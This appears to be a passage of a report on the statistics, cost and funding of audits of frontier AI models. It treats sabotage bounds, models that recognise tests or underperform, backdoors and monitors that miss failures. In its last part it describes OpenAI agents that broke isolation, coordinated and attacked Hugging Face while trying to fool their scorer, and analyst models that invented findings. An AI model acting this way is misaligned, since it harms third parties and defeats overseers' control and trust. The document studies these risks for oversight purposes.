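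### Why the ranking survives when the level doesn't

Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved 30–70% of the time, because these give the most information about an agent's ability. In item response theory, which test designers use for school exams, the information from a task that agents solve with probability *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.25 for a task that half of them solve, but only about 0.05 for one that 95% solve. The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks.

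Ndzomga then checked how well reduced sets of tasks predicted the full results, including for new scaffolds and agents that appeared later. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation stayed between 0.90 and 0.96. But *R*², the share of the variation in full scores that the predictions explained, fell from 0.90 to as low as 0.54. On one web-browsing benchmark with an unfamiliar scaffold, the rank correlation stayed above 0.90 but *R*² was negative, meaning the predictions were worse than guessing the average score every time.

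Suppose a benchmark has 40 easy tasks, 40 medium ones and 20 hard ones. Earlier agents solved all the easy tasks and none of the hard ones, so the auditor runs only the medium tasks and adds 40 to the number solved.

| Agent | Middling tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Predicted score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier agent A | 20 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 60% | 60% |
| Earlier agent B | 30 of 40 | 0 of 20 | 70% | 70% |
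| New agent C | 36 of 40 | 15 of 20 | 76% | 91% |

The predicted order is correct, but the new agent's predicted score is 15 points too low. If a better scaffold added ten points to every agent's full score, the order would stay the same but every predicted score would be wrong.

A safety auditor most needs the hardest tasks, because a new dangerous ability would appear on them first. But those tasks are worse for ranking agents. When Ndzomga used only them, the rank correlation fell to 0.64, because most agents failed them all. Ndzomga advises against using the reduced sets for claims about absolute capability and recommends a full run after any large jump in ability. An auditor can use a reduced set to decide which of five models to examine first, but not to decide whether any of them is below a 20% threshold.

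### Stopping attempts early

Another way to save compute is to run every task but stop each attempt once its result looks certain. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does this with two small classifiers trained on more than 21,000 finished attempts by other agents. After each step, one classifier estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed, and the other estimates the probability that it will fail. For example, an agent that keeps making the same edit and getting the same error message will probably fail. When either probability reaches a set threshold, the program stops the attempt and records the predicted result.

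The threshold determines how much accuracy the evaluator trades for savings. These are the results for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems:

| Threshold | Steps saved | Average error in an agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 17% | 0.6 points |
| 0.95 | 26% | 1.1 points |
| 0.90 | 43% | 2.3 points |
| 0.75 | 63% | 4.1 points |

The predictions were less reliable for unfamiliar agents. On TerminalBench, when the agent's scaffold was not in the classifiers' training data, predictions of success at the recommended threshold were right only 69% of the time, compared with 92% for predictions of failure.

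An auditor could therefore stop only the attempts that look like failures. Stopping an attempt that would have succeeded would then count it as a failure, so the score would still be a lower bound, as it is under a token limit. But the stopped attempts could have shown whether the model recovers from a bad start, and the classifiers were trained on attempts by agents that may have been worse at recovering than the model being audited.

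In Shi and colleagues' tests, early stopping tended to lower the strongest agents' scores the most. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool use, stopping only the attempts predicted to fail lowered the top three agents' scores by 1.2 to 2.2 points, compared with an average of 0.9 for all 22 agents. This must be partly because stronger agents have more attempts that would succeed but could be stopped by mistake. Shi and colleagues recommend early stopping for repeated tests during development and full attempts for final scores.

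### Predicting agent scores from quick questions

Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, avoid running the agent at all. They started with 19 benchmarks of quick questions on subjects such as logic, planning and following instructions. For each of four agent benchmarks, they chose 100 questions, favouring those on which the models' results best matched their ranking as agents. A linear regression then turns a model's answers into a predicted agent score:

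predicted score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀*x*₁₀₀

Here *x*_i is the model's score on question *i*, and the weights *w*_i come from models whose agent scores Song and colleagues already knew. They predicted the score of each of 14 models using the other 13. The average error was 3.8 percentage points, and the method put 84% of pairs of models in the right order. At their prices for Claude Sonnet 4.5, running SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while 100 questions, typically about a cent each, cost about a dollar.

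A small average error can be misleading if the models have similar scores. On SWE-bench Verified, the error was only 2.1 points, but the rank correlation was 0.67, the lowest of the four benchmarks. Guessing the average score for every model would probably have given an error nearly as small.

SWE-bench Verified contains no images, yet 65 of the 100 questions that Song and colleagues' method chose for it test visual understanding. They explain that most of the models could already answer the programming questions, so the visual ones separated the models better. The method therefore depends on a correlation among these 14 models, in which those better at visual puzzles also tended to be better at fixing software. A model that can't process images might still be an excellent programmer, but the formula would give it a poor score.

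Song and colleagues name this as the main limitation, since the error may grow when a new model differs from those they used to fit the formula. An auditor would have particular reason to worry about a model trained heavily on hacking, because its hacking ability could be far above what its general ability suggests. The 3.8-point error is an average over past models, so the error for a new model could be larger. A developer that knew the 100 questions could also change the predicted score without changing the model's ability as an agent.

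### Fewer attempts

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each of *n* independent attempts, the standard error of its measured success rate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A 95% margin of error is about twice that.

This error is large for *The Last Ones*, AISI's simulated attack on a company network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and an earlier version in 3 of 10. Each rate has a standard error of about 15 points, and the 30-point difference between them has a standard error of about 21 points. With ten attempts each, two equally capable versions would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The results therefore show that both versions can carry out the attack, but are weak evidence that the newer one is better at it.

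Most evaluations use several tasks and repeat each one, and attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. If *ρ* is the correlation between two attempts at one task, the standard error for *m* tasks with *k* attempts each is

√( *p*(1 − *p*)/(*mk*) × [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*] )

With a success rate of 50% and *ρ* = 0.6, this gives:

| Design | Attempts | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 78 tasks, one attempt each | 78 | 5.7 points |
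| 78 tasks, ten attempts each | 780 | 4.5 points |
| 780 tasks, one attempt each | 780 | 1.8 points |

The real standard error for the second row is two and a half times the 1.8 points an auditor would report if she treated the 780 attempts as independent. Making ten times as many attempts at the same tasks barely improves the estimate of how the model would do on other tasks of this kind. If she only wants to know how the model does on these 78 tasks, the repeats help much more, bringing the standard error down to 1.1 points.

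Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is, which a single attempt per task can't. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark where an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed in all eight runs. The eight-run rate would have been only 1.7% if every task had the same 60% chance of success and the runs were independent, and 60% if the agent always solved the same tasks. The agent could, for example, always solve a quarter of the tasks and solve the rest 47% of the time, which would fit both results.

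That agent would solve more than 99% of the tasks at least once in eight runs. A company that wants to rely on it should look at the 25%, but an auditor worried about hacking should look at the 99%, because an attacker who can try again needs only one success. With one run per task, both would see 60%. Doing every run eight times would raise the cost of Kapoor and colleagues' $40,000 evaluation to about $320,000.

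### How many clean runs rule out a rare failure?

Some behaviours would matter even if they were very rare, such as an agent sabotaging the work it was given. The first section's bound for harmful answers applies here too. After *n* independent runs without the behaviour, an auditor can be 95% confident that its rate *p* is below about 3/*n*. This bound, known as the rule of three, comes from solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p* when *p* is small. If the behaviour appears once in the *n* runs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and if it appears twice, to about 6.3/*n*.

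The previous section mentioned Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks. AISI reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on it. At that price, the bounds cost:

| Upper bound on the rate | Clean runs needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $50,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $504,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | $504 million |

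The bound in the last row costs almost three times as much as training the reference model. The same bound cost $4,200 for answers of 1,000 tokens. Even a bound of 1 in 10,000 may not be enough, because a model that performs a million agent runs a day could still show the behaviour in up to 100 of them.

The rule also works in reverse, for a model that never fails. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke into Zero Energy in all 12 runs. Solving (1 − *p*)^12 = 0.05 for the failure rate *p* gives 22%, so an auditor can be 95% confident that the model succeeds at least 78% of the time. This bound applies only to the same network under the same conditions. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, so the result doesn't give a success rate against a company that is defending itself.

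Clustering weakens these bounds too. Suppose an auditor runs an agent ten times on each of 30 tasks and sees no sabotage. If the agent either always or never sabotages a given task, she has only 30 independent observations, and her bound is 10% rather than the 1% that 300 independent runs would give.

### Estimating rates too low to observe

To get below 3/*n* without more runs, the auditor has to make assumptions. For short answers, she can calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer from the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, even if the model would give that answer only once in a million tries. Suppose the highest probability she finds is one in a million among 100 prompts, one in 100,000 among 1,000 prompts and one in 10,000 among 10,000 prompts. If the trend continues, the worst of a million prompts would produce the harmful answer 1% of the time.

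This forecast assumes that the worst prompts in the larger set follow the same trend as those in her sample. A backdoor breaks that assumption, because she can't detect it from the trend unless her sample includes the trigger.

For long agent runs, the auditor can split the behaviour into stages. Suppose an agent notices a chance to sabotage its task in 1 in 20 runs, acts on it in 1 in 50 of those cases and succeeds in 1 in 10 attempts. Multiplying these rates gives one successful sabotage per 10,000 runs. She could estimate the rate for each stage from 500 runs, starting the later stages from saved points in earlier runs. These 1,500 runs would cost at most $252,000, compared with $5 million for 30,000 full runs. If the 1,500 runs were all independent, the standard error would be about 40% of the estimated overall rate.

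In practice, the error would be larger because the first 500 runs would provide only about 25 starting points for the second stage, and runs from the same starting point tend to have the same outcome. The method also misses any sabotage that doesn't pass through the stages she chose.

### Why a failed attempt doesn't show inability

A model that breaks into a test network is able to do so, but a model that fails may have the ability too. It may have failed because the scaffold was poor, the token budget was too small, or the software around the model broke. Hugging Face reports that problems with the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs on two of Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks.

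The model may also refuse the task. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the Zero Energy test, so its results show what the models can do, not what the public versions would agree to do. An auditor who left the safeguards on wouldn't have to negotiate special access, but couldn't tell whether a model was refusing a task or unable to do it.

A task may even be impossible. The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a network with no intentional route to compromise. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but that alone couldn't show whether the model was too weak or the network had no way in. Both Astra models succeeded, which proved that the network could be compromised.

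An auditor who suspects a hidden ability can fine-tune the model, training it a little further on examples of success. Three passes over 1,000 examples of 50,000 tokens each would cost about $630 on the reference model. The examples themselves could cost $800,000 if each shows an expert's solution to an eight-hour task, at $100 an hour, unless another model has already solved similar tasks. The auditor also needs the weights or a fine-tuning service from the developer, and then has to repeat the $54,000 evaluation.

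Without examples to train on, an auditor can use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successes. Training on 10,000 attempts of a million tokens each would cost about $56,000. But this works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so it would not work on a model that deliberately fails every attempt.

If the fine-tuned model solves tasks that it failed before and wasn't trained on, the auditor knows that anyone able to fine-tune it could get the same ability with similar resources. This matters most for models whose weights are public. The improvement doesn't prove that the original model already had the ability, because the training may have taught it. A big improvement after a few examples suggests that the ability was already there, and the auditor can check by giving the same training to another model of similar general ability. If fine-tuning doesn't help, the auditor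 has better evidence that the model lacks the ability, but different examples or longer training might still have worked.

### When the model recognises the test

Since 2025, developers and outside evaluators have repeatedly reported that frontier models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. A model that recognizes a test could behave better than usual or hide an ability, and running the same test more times wouldn't reveal either.

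Suppose a model sabotages its work with probability *p* in real use, recognises a test with probability *q*, and never sabotages anything when it does. The rate the auditor measures is then *p*(1 − *q*), so after *n* clean runs the rule of three gives

*p* < 3 / [*n*(1 − *q*)]

With 3,000 clean runs and a model that never recognises tests, the bound is 0.1%. If the model recognises 99% of tests, the bound is 10%. If it recognises 99.9%, the bound is 100%, so the auditor learns nothing about real use from the 3,000 runs. If it recognises every test, no number of runs is enough.

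The auditor can make *q* smaller by building tests from real tasks and real company systems, but she can't calculate a bound without knowing how small *q* is. Counting how often the model mentions being tested gives only a minimum for *q*, because a model can recognise a test without saying so.

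## Can a few exact measurements restore a guarantee that an approximation lost?

An auditor often has an approximate method she can run on every case and an exact one that takes too much compute to run on more than a few. If she runs both on a random sample, she can measure the approximate method's average error and correct its result accordingly.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often the reference model gives harmful answers. A second model, acting as a judge, reads 10,000 answers and marks 12% of them as harmful. With that many answers, the margin of error is only 0.6 percentage points, but it accounts only for sampling noise, not for the judge's mistakes. Experts then read another 400 randomly chosen answers, and the judge marks those too.

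| | Judge says harmful | Judge says harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Experts say harmful | 36 | 28 |
| Experts say harmless | 8 | 328 |

The experts find 64 harmful answers (16%) and the judge 44 (11%). The judge's rate is 5 points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate is 12% + 5% = 17%.

### Why the correction works with a bad judge

Let *f* be the cheap measurement and *Y* the exact one. With *N* cases that have only the cheap measurement and *n* that have both, the estimate is

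(average of *f* over the *N* cases) + (average of *Y* − *f* over the *n* cases)

Over many repetitions, this estimate averages E[*f*] + E[*Y*] − E[*f*] = E[*Y*]. The approximate measurement cancels, so the estimate is unbiased even if the judge answers at random. The auditor must choose the *n* cases at random from the same population, and nobody may use them to adjust the judge first.

The quality of the judge affects the variance:

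Var(*f*)/*N* + Var(*Y* − *f*)/*n*

In the example, the standard error is 1.5 points, compared with 1.8 for the experts' 400 answers alone. With a coin-tossing judge it would be 3.1, so the auditor would do better to ignore the judge. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, prevent this by giving the cheap measurement a weight *λ*:

(average of *Y* over *n*) + *λ* × (average of *f* over *N* − average of *f* over *n*)

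The judge marked 12% of the large set as harmful but 11% of the experts' 400. Those 400 therefore probably contain slightly too few harmful answers, so the formula multiplies the difference by a weight and adds it to the experts' result. The best weight is Cov(*Y*, *f*)/[(1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*f*)], which is 0.71 here and gives an estimate of 16.7% with a standard error of 1.4 points. If the judge's labels don't correlate with the experts', the weight is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the experts' result.

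Statisticians call *f* a control variate, and survey researchers have long used the unweighted version. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) applied the idea to systems that write summaries and answer questions. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it to medians and regression coefficients, and most work on AI evaluation now calls the method by that paper's title.

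Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested this correction on comparisons of translation systems in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* The 95% confidence intervals from one language-model judge alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from human scores alone. The usual formula can produce intervals that are too narrow when the human-scored sample is small, so the paper also offers a test that doesn't assume normally distributed errors.

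The auditor also has to fix her sampling plan in advance. If she looks at early results and then sends more of the surprising cases to the experts, the simple formula no longer applies. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a version of the formula for rankings in which earlier results determine which models to compare next.

### What a correlation buys

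With the best weight, the variance is

Var(*Y*) × [(1 − *r*²)/*n* + *r*²/(*n* + *N*)]

where *r* is the correlation between the cheap and exact measurements. The auditor averages the part of *Y* that the cheap method can predict over all the cases, but the rest over only the *n* exact ones. If cheap measurements are plentiful, the second term vanishes and each exact measurement is worth 1/(1 − *r*²) measurements without the correction.

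| Correlation *r* | What one exact measurement is worth |
|---|---|
| 0.18 | 1.03 |
| 0.40 | 1.2 |
| 0.63 (the judge in the example) | 1.7 |
| 0.71 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

Weak proxies do little to reduce the number of exact measurements needed. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) used GPT-5.2 to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The model agreed with people 68% of the time, but the correlation was only 0.18, which would save about 3% of the human labels.

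Evaluators often report how often a judge agrees with experts, but agreement can be high even when the correlation, *r*, is low. If the tested model is right 90% of the time, a judge that marks every answer correct agrees with the experts 90% of the time, yet provides no information. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for right-or-wrong scores, no unbiased method that uses such judgments can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *r*²). They also prove that *r*² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth no more often than the tested model is right, so such a judge can at most halve the number of labels. In their experiments with right-or-wrong judgments, the reduction exceeded a factor of two only when leading models of the time judged a much weaker one.

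This limit matters most for frontier models, which may be better than any available judge. It doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a script confirms that an agent has broken into a server.

The correlation also has to hold from case to case. Chaganty and colleagues found that an automatic text-overlap score ranked whole question-answering systems much as people did, but its correlation with human judgments of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. Across their tasks, the correction reduced the cost by 7–13%. Song and colleagues' method predicts agent scores from quick questions, but it gives one prediction per model and none per task, so an auditor who runs a random sample of the agent tasks has no per-task predictions to compare with the results.

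Chance variation between attempts also limits how much an approximation can help. The previous section's example assumed a correlation of 0.6 between two attempts at the same task. Under that assumption, even a perfect measure of each task's difficulty would have an *r*² of only 0.6 with the result of a single attempt, so using it would make each exact attempt as informative as at most 2.5 exact attempts alone.

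### Finishing only some of the attempts

Cheap measurements aren't free, either. If one costs a fraction *c* of an exact one, the correction pays only when

√(1 − *r*²) + *r*√*c* < 1

At *r* = 0.9, the approximate method can use up to 39% as much compute as the exact one, but at *r* = 0.4 it must use less than 4.4%.

For agents, an approximate measurement that stops runs early can be turned into an exact one by continuing them. Suppose an auditor runs the reference model on 1,000 tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and it solves 120. Those stay solved at a higher limit, so only the 880 failures are in doubt. Using two-stage sampling, she picks 300 of the failures at random and lets them continue to 50 million tokens, and 44 succeed. Her estimate of the success rate at the higher limit is 12% + 88% × 44/300, or about 25%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

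The compute costs at most $23,300, compared with up to $28,700 to reach the same accuracy by giving every attempt the full budget. The saving is modest, but the auditor gets an unbiased estimate of the score at 50 million tokens instead of a lower bound. The correction can't do better than the exact measurement, though, so the corrected score is still too low if the model would succeed with 500 million tokens, or if it detects the test and deliberately underperforms.

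### Neurons and training documents

In mechanistic analysis, one exact patch costs less than attribution patching, which estimates every neuron's effect at once, so an auditor interested in a single neuron can just patch it. Correcting attribution patching with exact patches is useful for averages over many neurons, such as the average size of a neuron's effect in each layer. Measuring this average exactly over 100 pairs of prompts would cost about $9.1 million per layer. The auditor could instead run attribution patching on all the pairs for 60 cents, then correct its estimates by patching 1,000 random combinations of neuron, position and prompt pair in each layer, for $1.39 per layer.

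How much she gains depends on how well the estimates correlate with the exact effects. Where Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found almost no correlation for attribution patching, the correction would gain almost nothing. Their propagation rules reached a correlation of 0.956, which would make each exact patch as informative as 11.6 without the correction. Effects are often concentrated in a few neurons that a random sample would probably miss, so she should patch the highest-ranked neurons separately, as the corrected version of attribution patching already does, and use the random sample for the rest.

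For training data, each exact measurement is a retraining run. Suppose the auditor wants the average leave-one-out effect of one publisher's documents, and her influence scores correlate with retraining results at 0.40, the level researchers measured on GPT-2. Combining the scores with 50 retraining runs would give about the same precision as 60 runs alone. Those 50 runs cost $400,000 for fine-tuning data, at $8,000 each, and $8.7 billion for pretraining data. The correlation would probably be lower than 0.40, because the researchers averaged each effect over 50 random seeds to remove noise, while each of the auditor's measurements comes from a single run.

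### Delayed acceptance for weight-space sampling

The correction can't be used for weight-space sampling on a frontier model. The auditor wants the average loss over a distribution of weight settings, but SGLD may sample from a different distribution. She would need some samples from the correct distribution to fix the average, and nobody can produce those at this scale.

The closest equivalent is delayed acceptance, which puts a cheap test before the exact accept-or-reject decision. *Adaptive, delayed-acceptance MCMC for targets with expensive likelihoods* (2015) describes the two stages. The sampler first decides whether to move from *w* to *w*′ using a cheap approximation p̂ of the posterior *p*, for example one based on a small sample of the data:

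*α*₁ = min(1, [p̂(*w*′) *q*(*w*|*w*′)] / [p̂(*w*) *q*(*w*′|*w*)])

If the proposal passes, the sampler computes the loss on the full dataset and accepts the move with probability

*α*₂ = min(1, [*p*(*w*′) p̂(*w*)] / [*p*(*w*) p̂(*w*′)])

The second stage corrects the errors of the first. If the approximation makes *w*′ look three times better relative to *w* than it really is, the second ratio is one third. The chain therefore still converges to exactly *p*(*w*) however crude the approximation is, though a bad one makes it take longer.

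*Delayed acceptance sampling with Hamiltonian proposal subchains for random field materials inference* (2026) used a small neural network as the approximation in a materials problem, and its sampler was over 60 times more efficient than a basic Metropolis sampler. But the method saves compute only on proposals that fail the first stage. For the reference model, the sampler can't move to a new setting without a $56 million pass over the training data. If the first stage rejected 90% of 2,000 proposals, passes for the other 200 would cost about $11 billion.

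Quiroz, Tran and colleagues (2015), in *Speeding Up MCMC by Delayed Acceptance and Data Subsampling*, avoid the full pass by estimating the second stage from a subsample as well. The chain then converges to an approximation of the posterior, with an error that shrinks with the square of the subsample's size. Prado, Nemeth and Sherlock (2024), in *Metropolis-Hastings with Scalable Subsampling*, keep the exact posterior while using only a few data points in most steps. They use a Taylor expansion as a control variate to predict each data point's change in log-likelihood, then correct the prediction on a random subsample. This requires a proven limit on the prediction's error for every data point, which they derive for four kinds of regression model.

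*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) reports that no comparable bound is known for neural networks under the exact subsampling method it considers, and that computing one numerically would take at least as much work as a full pass over the data. Until someone derives a usable bound, an auditor can't get exact samples from a frontier model's posterior with a feasible amount of compute.

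### A corrected average doesn't correct the worst case

The correction applies only to the average, so each individual estimate is as wrong as before. Suppose an auditor patches 3,000 random neuron positions exactly and finds that attribution patching missed no large effects among them. She can be 95% confident that it misses large effects at fewer than one in a thousand positions. But the reference model has 6.6 billion neuron positions on a 1,000-token prompt, so attribution patching could still have missed large effects at up to 6.6 million of them. If only one position has a large effect, the chance that her sample included it was about one in two million.

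Rare failures cause the same problem. Suppose a low-compute monitor flags one agent run in 10,000 as sabotage, and experts check 3,000 random runs and find no sabotage that it missed. The rate of missed sabotage could still be one in 1,000, ten times the rate the monitor flags. The variance formula would give a misleadingly tiny margin of error, because with no disagreements in the sample, the estimated variance of *Y* − *f* is zero. The auditor should instead use the rule of three, which gives the upper bound of one in 1,000.

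Checking every flagged run helps with false alarms, but the missed failures are among the unflagged runs, and the auditor doesn't know which of those to check. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) proposes amplifying a specified failure until it is common enough to measure, then working back to the original rate. To do this, the auditor has to know which failure to look for and assume how the amplified rate relates to the original one.

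Completeness is even harder to guarantee, because random sampling requires a list to sample from. An auditor can check whether the labels are right on a random sample of a dictionary's latents, but that sample won't include concepts that have no latent in the dictionary.

### Does a method that works on small models work on large ones?

When researchers can't make exact measurements on the frontier model, they usually check a method on small models and assume that it also works on large ones. The evidence for that assumption is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests of influence scores, EK-FAC and the AdamW method with sampled weights both lost accuracy between 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, but lost little more between 1.5 billion and 7 billion. Their accuracy could be levelling off, or it could fall again in a model as large as the reference model, which has 57 times as many active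 parameters as the largest model tested.

A method can also fail because the new model is better than the models used to check it. Dorner and colleagues prove a case of this for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and an auditor uses its answers as the answer key. Models A and B both get those 80 right, and A gets 5 of the other 20 right while B gets 15. Because the judge's answers to those 20 are wrong, the auditor scores A at 95 and B at 85, even though B answered 10 more questions correctly.

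| | True score | Score against the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

The judge marks the better model down each time that model is right and the judge is wrong, so the ranking is exactly reversed. The same judge could have ranked weaker models correctly, but a correction measured on those models wouldn't help, because the judge's bias depends on which model it is judging.

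Milder changes also reduce accuracy. Ndzomga's best reduced task set explained 90% of the variation in full scores when each agent was predicted from all the others, but 71% when later agents were predicted only from earlier ones.

An auditor can make the assumption easier to falsify by measuring a method's accuracy at several model sizes, publishing a prediction for the next size with a margin of error, and then running the exact test. A result outside the margin would show that the trend doesn't hold. But for influence estimation, increasing both parameters and training tokens tenfold multiplies the compute by 100. Fifty retraining runs would cost about $870,000 for a version of the reference model with 4 billion active parameters and $87 million for one with 40 billion.

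A correct prediction at 40 billion parameters would make the method more credible at 400 billion but wouldn't give a guarantee. The experts' 400 answers supported a margin of error because every answer had the same chance of being selected. The frontier model couldn't have been selected as one of the small models, so no sampling theorem justifies extending their results to it. Larger models may also do things the small ones can't, such as recognising that they are being tested.

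Auditors have to rely on this assumption for pretraining influence and weight-space sampling, but they have no reason to do so for attribution patching, because a thousand exact patches on the reference model itself cost $1.39.

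## Who pays for audits of frontier models today?

An auditor needs money, compute and access to the model for every exact measurement. A developer testing its own model has all three. An outside auditor usually has to get them from different people, and the scarcest limits what she can measure.

### Where the money comes from

Developers do much of the testing themselves, and the frontier AI laws of California and New York rely on developers' own risk assessments.

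Donors pay for METR, a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR lists foundations, private donors and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses "significant free tokens" from the companies whose models it studies, so it relies on them for some of its compute.

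Taxpayers fund AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Tokens can be a small expense for such an institute. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network would cost about $2,000 at the median price. But those tests also required special access, because AISI ran them with the model's cyber safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do.

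Commercial evaluators work for paying clients, often the developers whose models they examine, and can face costs long before testing begins. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that his company had been asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy details of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, compared with $54,000 in compute to run the reference model on 78 cyber tasks. One frontier developer dismissed his concern and suggested letting its model search the internet for new flaws.

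### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented recent case began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended, and they were looking for ways to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI invited three researchers to investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

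METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes its terms in unusual detail. METR took no payment, but OpenAI supplied the data, the working space and free credits for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The team used about $400,000 worth of credits in six days, which is more than seven times the compute cost of the 78-task evaluation but only 0.2% of the cost of training the reference model.

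The investigators needed the credits because they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Suppose a typical transcript has 5 million tokens, or 3.75 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would take 250 hours to read it, and reading all 1,300 would take about 160 working years. So the team had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do most of the reading, and the team checked what it could by hand.

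OpenAI also limited how fast the team could work. The limit was 40 million tokens per minute at first, 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. At the assumed transcript length, one pass through all the transcripts would take 2 hours 43 minutes at the first limit and 16 minutes at the last. Investigators who think of a new question after every pass can ask far more questions in the same time at the higher limit.

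The original plan was for two days on site. At that stage the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the team couldn't use them to estimate what share of the agents joined the attack. After the team raised questions about the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them 1,196 transcripts (some of which they already had) of agents that had used the main message board. With these, the team could report that over 90% of the 533 agents active there before the attack quickly joined in.

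To check whether the larger set was complete, the team sampled 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. The design is sound, and an outsider can calculate how much it could show. Even if the team had traced all 100 messages, they could only have concluded, by the rule of three, that the missing share was below 3%.

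### What the company decided

OpenAI set the dates the investigation could cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published as suitable for such an inquiry, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the design of the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate. An official deciding whether OpenAI could safely continue would probably want the answers to all four questions.

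OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except the general scope and terms. For example, it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so the team paraphrased others. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the text didn't mention, and it stated that OpenAI had not. Readers therefore know that the investigators didn't think the missing material would change their conclusions.

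About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had cut off access to after the incident. The investigators couldn't query it, and OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either. So although the investigators had a detailed record of what the agents did, they couldn't take any of the four kinds of measurement on the main model.

### Does it matter that OpenAI supplied the credits?

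Stan (2026) points out in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI's credits paid for the inquiry into its own agents, and that the analysis ran on a model from the same family as those in the attack. According to METR, that model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also used in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents.

The objection to the credits is weaker than it looks. METR could perhaps have raised $400,000 from donors, but it would still have needed OpenAI's transcripts and higher rate limits. It also needed a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that block hacking-related text, which it called crucial to the work. An ordinary paying customer might not have been able to finish the analysis. The credits also probably cost OpenAI much less than $400,000. An outsider testing the reference model at Claude Opus 4.6's list price would pay 4 to 11 times the cost of the compute.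 If similar ratios held here, the compute for the credits cost OpenAI $36,000 to $100,000.

A company can influence an auditor without paying it, because the company can refuse the next investigation. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." METR acknowledges in a footnote that the investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions, which are unflattering to OpenAI, but readers cannot tell how the report would have differed without that concern.

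Using GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst is a more serious problem, as the investigators themselves explain. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data when drawing an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless-looking label, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators often found that GPT-5.6 Sol adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about too readily. They saw no case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

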